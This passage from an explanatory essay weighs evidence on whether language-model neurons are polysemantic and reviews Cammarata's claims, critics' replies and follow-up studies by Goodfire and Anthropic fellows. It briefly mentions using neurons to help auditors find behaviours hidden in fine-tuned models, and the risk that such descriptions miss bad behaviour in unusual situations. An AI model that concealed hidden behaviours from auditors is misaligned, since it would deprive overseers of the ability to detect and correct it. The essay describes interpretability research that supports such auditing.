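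This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's messy late layers, which Cammarata blames on faults in the architecture. But the evidence depends on who decides that a neuron is "easy to interpret". The comparison would be much stronger if the judges didn't know the network's size or the hypothesis.

### What the percentages measure

The rise from 1.7% of neurons to about 90% attracted the most attention. The two percentages come from different models and measure different things.

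| Model and year | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons for which a short explanation captures over half the variation in activity | 1.7% of 307,200 |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% of a random 500 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

The first figure comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for every neuron in the model. The score measured how well someone could predict the neuron's activity from the explanation alone. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports that 5,203 neurons, 1.7% of the total, had explanations that captured more than half the variation. OpenAI noted at the time that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did,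 and that some neurons might represent single concepts that humans have no words for. So the low figure does not show that the other 98.3% of neurons were arbitrary mixtures.

The second figure is the fairest comparison because it concerns the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata, now using modern AI tools, found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference from 1.7%. Better tools and a more generous definition can together explain it. Someone would have to apply the 2023 score to explanations written with today's tools to find out how much each contributed.

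Weak activations show why the definition matters. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. The explanation "the *Titanic*" might capture less than half of the variation in such a neuron's activity. That explanation would fail by the 2023 standard, but under the new count the neuron has one main job.

The third figure counts poles, which are the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. A neuron in a modern language model can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two ends may respond to different things. If 90% of poles have one main job and the failures are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each end, and for some of those the two jobs may be unrelated. Another 7% or so of the poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary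 and warns that the results depend on the chosen thresholds. He says he included a single number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

### How people received it

People outside interpretability were often more excited about the essay than people in the field. An OpenAI employee known as roon suggested that people might remember it as "a major moment in scientific history". In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Evžen Wybitul, whose feed was split between ecstatic OpenAI staff from outside the field and interpretability researchers who said the essay was fine. That is one person's impression, but Mosbach and colleagues' survey also found that outsiders were more generous than insiders about what interpretability had achieved. thezvi calls the work a solid contribution that is overstated in places, and points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

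Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports. Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also worries that even a description of what each neuron usually does would be incomplete, because a harmless-looking neuron could contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with others.

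That second objection would hold even if Cammarata were right about every neuron, and he accepts that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, quotes two harsher critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work inside, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far.

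Goodfire, his employer, sells interpretability, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. It benefits if customers believe that researchers can understand large models. But the company previously backed the approach that the essay criticises. It trained an SAE on Llama 3, and Sequoia Capital, an investor, advertises Goodfire's "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders" in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Goodfire's interest is a good reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't explain why the company would favour neurons over SAEs.

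### Evidence since October

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November. It studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it doesn't directly check the 90% figure. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations, although an average can hide damage to rare behaviours, which auditors often look for.

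Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and tested the descriptions in three ways. From a description alone, a model could distinguish text that makes the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since the description "American places" would do well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. For a stricter test, they used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activity token by token. They switched the neuron off, replaced its strong activations with the simulated ones, and undid 73% of the repairable damage. Finally, agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

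These predictions could have failed, so the companion paper is much better evidence than the essay's audits. It also makes the more modest claim that most neurons have one computational role, or one that matters far more than the rest, but that some are "genuinely polysemantic". The paper adds that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one chooses to call a single concept, which concedes part of Nanda's point.

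The first substantial outside work, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), came two weeks later from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. If that vector mixed two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the wrong one. Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated concepts added at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

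One of their neurons, in a version of Llama 3.1, fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" each time, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, so it has a single function even though it looks polysemantic. This explanation differs from a shared shape or a chain of offshoots, but it also resolves the puzzle. A critic could still say that the two Johns share only a name, but the name is the word the model has to predict in both cases.

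Their findings are more convincing because Anthropic did much of the work on superposition and SAEs, and had no obvious reason to want neurons to do well. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

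Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference of the dog-and-heart kind. Another is that the residual stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. In GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons write to a stream with only 1,600 dimensions. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata can be correct about neurons while the toy models remain a good account of the stream.

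*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one aim of the field was to anticipate bad behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not predict it in those situations. Barez and colleagues still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis in November. They note that polysemantic neurons can have other causes, and that dictionary learning, the method behind SAEs, can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

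### Superposition by the four standards

Suppose a reviewer had judged superposition by fruitfulness, adoption, follow-up methods and usefulness in audits at three different times.

| Standard | 2022 | 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitful concept | Very promising, with little evidence from real networks | Strong record | Strong record, doubtful for neurons |
| Adoption of the term | Small | Wide | Wide, with more than one meaning |
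| Follow-up methods | Suggested | SAEs and many variants | SAEs in a smaller role, with neurons as a rival |
| Use in audits and safety work | None | Demonstrations | Some, through SAEs |

Even if Cammarata is right, the 2022 judgment that the toy models were fruitful would still hold. They defined superposition exactly and raised questions that people could investigate, such as how rare features must be before a network packs them together. But a careful reviewer in 2022 could also have asked for a second circuit like the one with the car and the dogs. The lack of one was as easy to notice then as it is now, and it should have lowered anybody's confidence that the toy models described large networks.

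People went on using the term after the essay, as in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, a November 2026 paper on how neurons work together. Liu, Miao and colleagues had likewise started from widespread polysemanticity in *NeuronScope* that January. If the original examples were misread, this adoption would look much less impressive, because much of it would rest on a few observations that hardly anyone re-examined, even though the cat and car images were public the whole time.

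The term's meaning has also become less definite. For Barez and colleagues, superposition means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, it means that features are each spread over several neurons and share some of them. If a model has two neurons and two features, with each feature spread over both neurons, it has superposition by the second definition but not by the first. Evidence that individual neurons have few unrelated functions could therefore count against one version of the hypothesis but not another.

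Credit for SAEs would need to be divided differently. Superposition inspired their use in interpretability, and Cammarata's findings don't change that, but they do raise the question of whether the method needs the hypothesis to be true. Anthropic trained its 2023 SAE on a layer of 512 neurons because it assumed that neurons were too mixed to study directly, and that reason would be weaker. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained on the residual stream, which isn't made of neurons, so the case for them would be largely unaffected.

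The audits would change least, because Anthropic checked its SAE findings about Claude Sonnet 4.5 by steering the model, and those results don't depend on why SAEs find useful directions. What an auditor should try next might well change, since neurons, unlike an SAE, don't have to be trained separately from the model. A fair comparison of neurons and SAEs on the same hidden behaviours would be more useful to auditors than an agreed definition of polysemanticity.

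A concept can organise years of work even if the claim that made it famous is wrong, as with Bohr's model of the atom. Superposition's claim about neurons is in serious doubt, but its mathematics is sound and its claim about the residual stream is plausible.

It is harder to tell how much superposition held back research, because records of fruitfulness list what a concept made possible but not what it discouraged. Superposition gave researchers a reason to stop looking at neurons, and Cammarata thinks the field lost years of ordinary science as a result. Some researchers, including Geva and colleagues, kept studying neurons. A larger effort may not have got much further, because the new results rely on AI agents that can run thousands of small experiments, and GPT-4 did badly at a simpler version of the job in 2023. The field probably lost some time, but less than the six years between *Zoom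 In* and the V shape.

Superposition also made its best test possible. Shrinking InceptionV1 and looking at its neurons was informative only because the hypothesis implies that a network with too few neurons should mix unrelated things in the same neuron.
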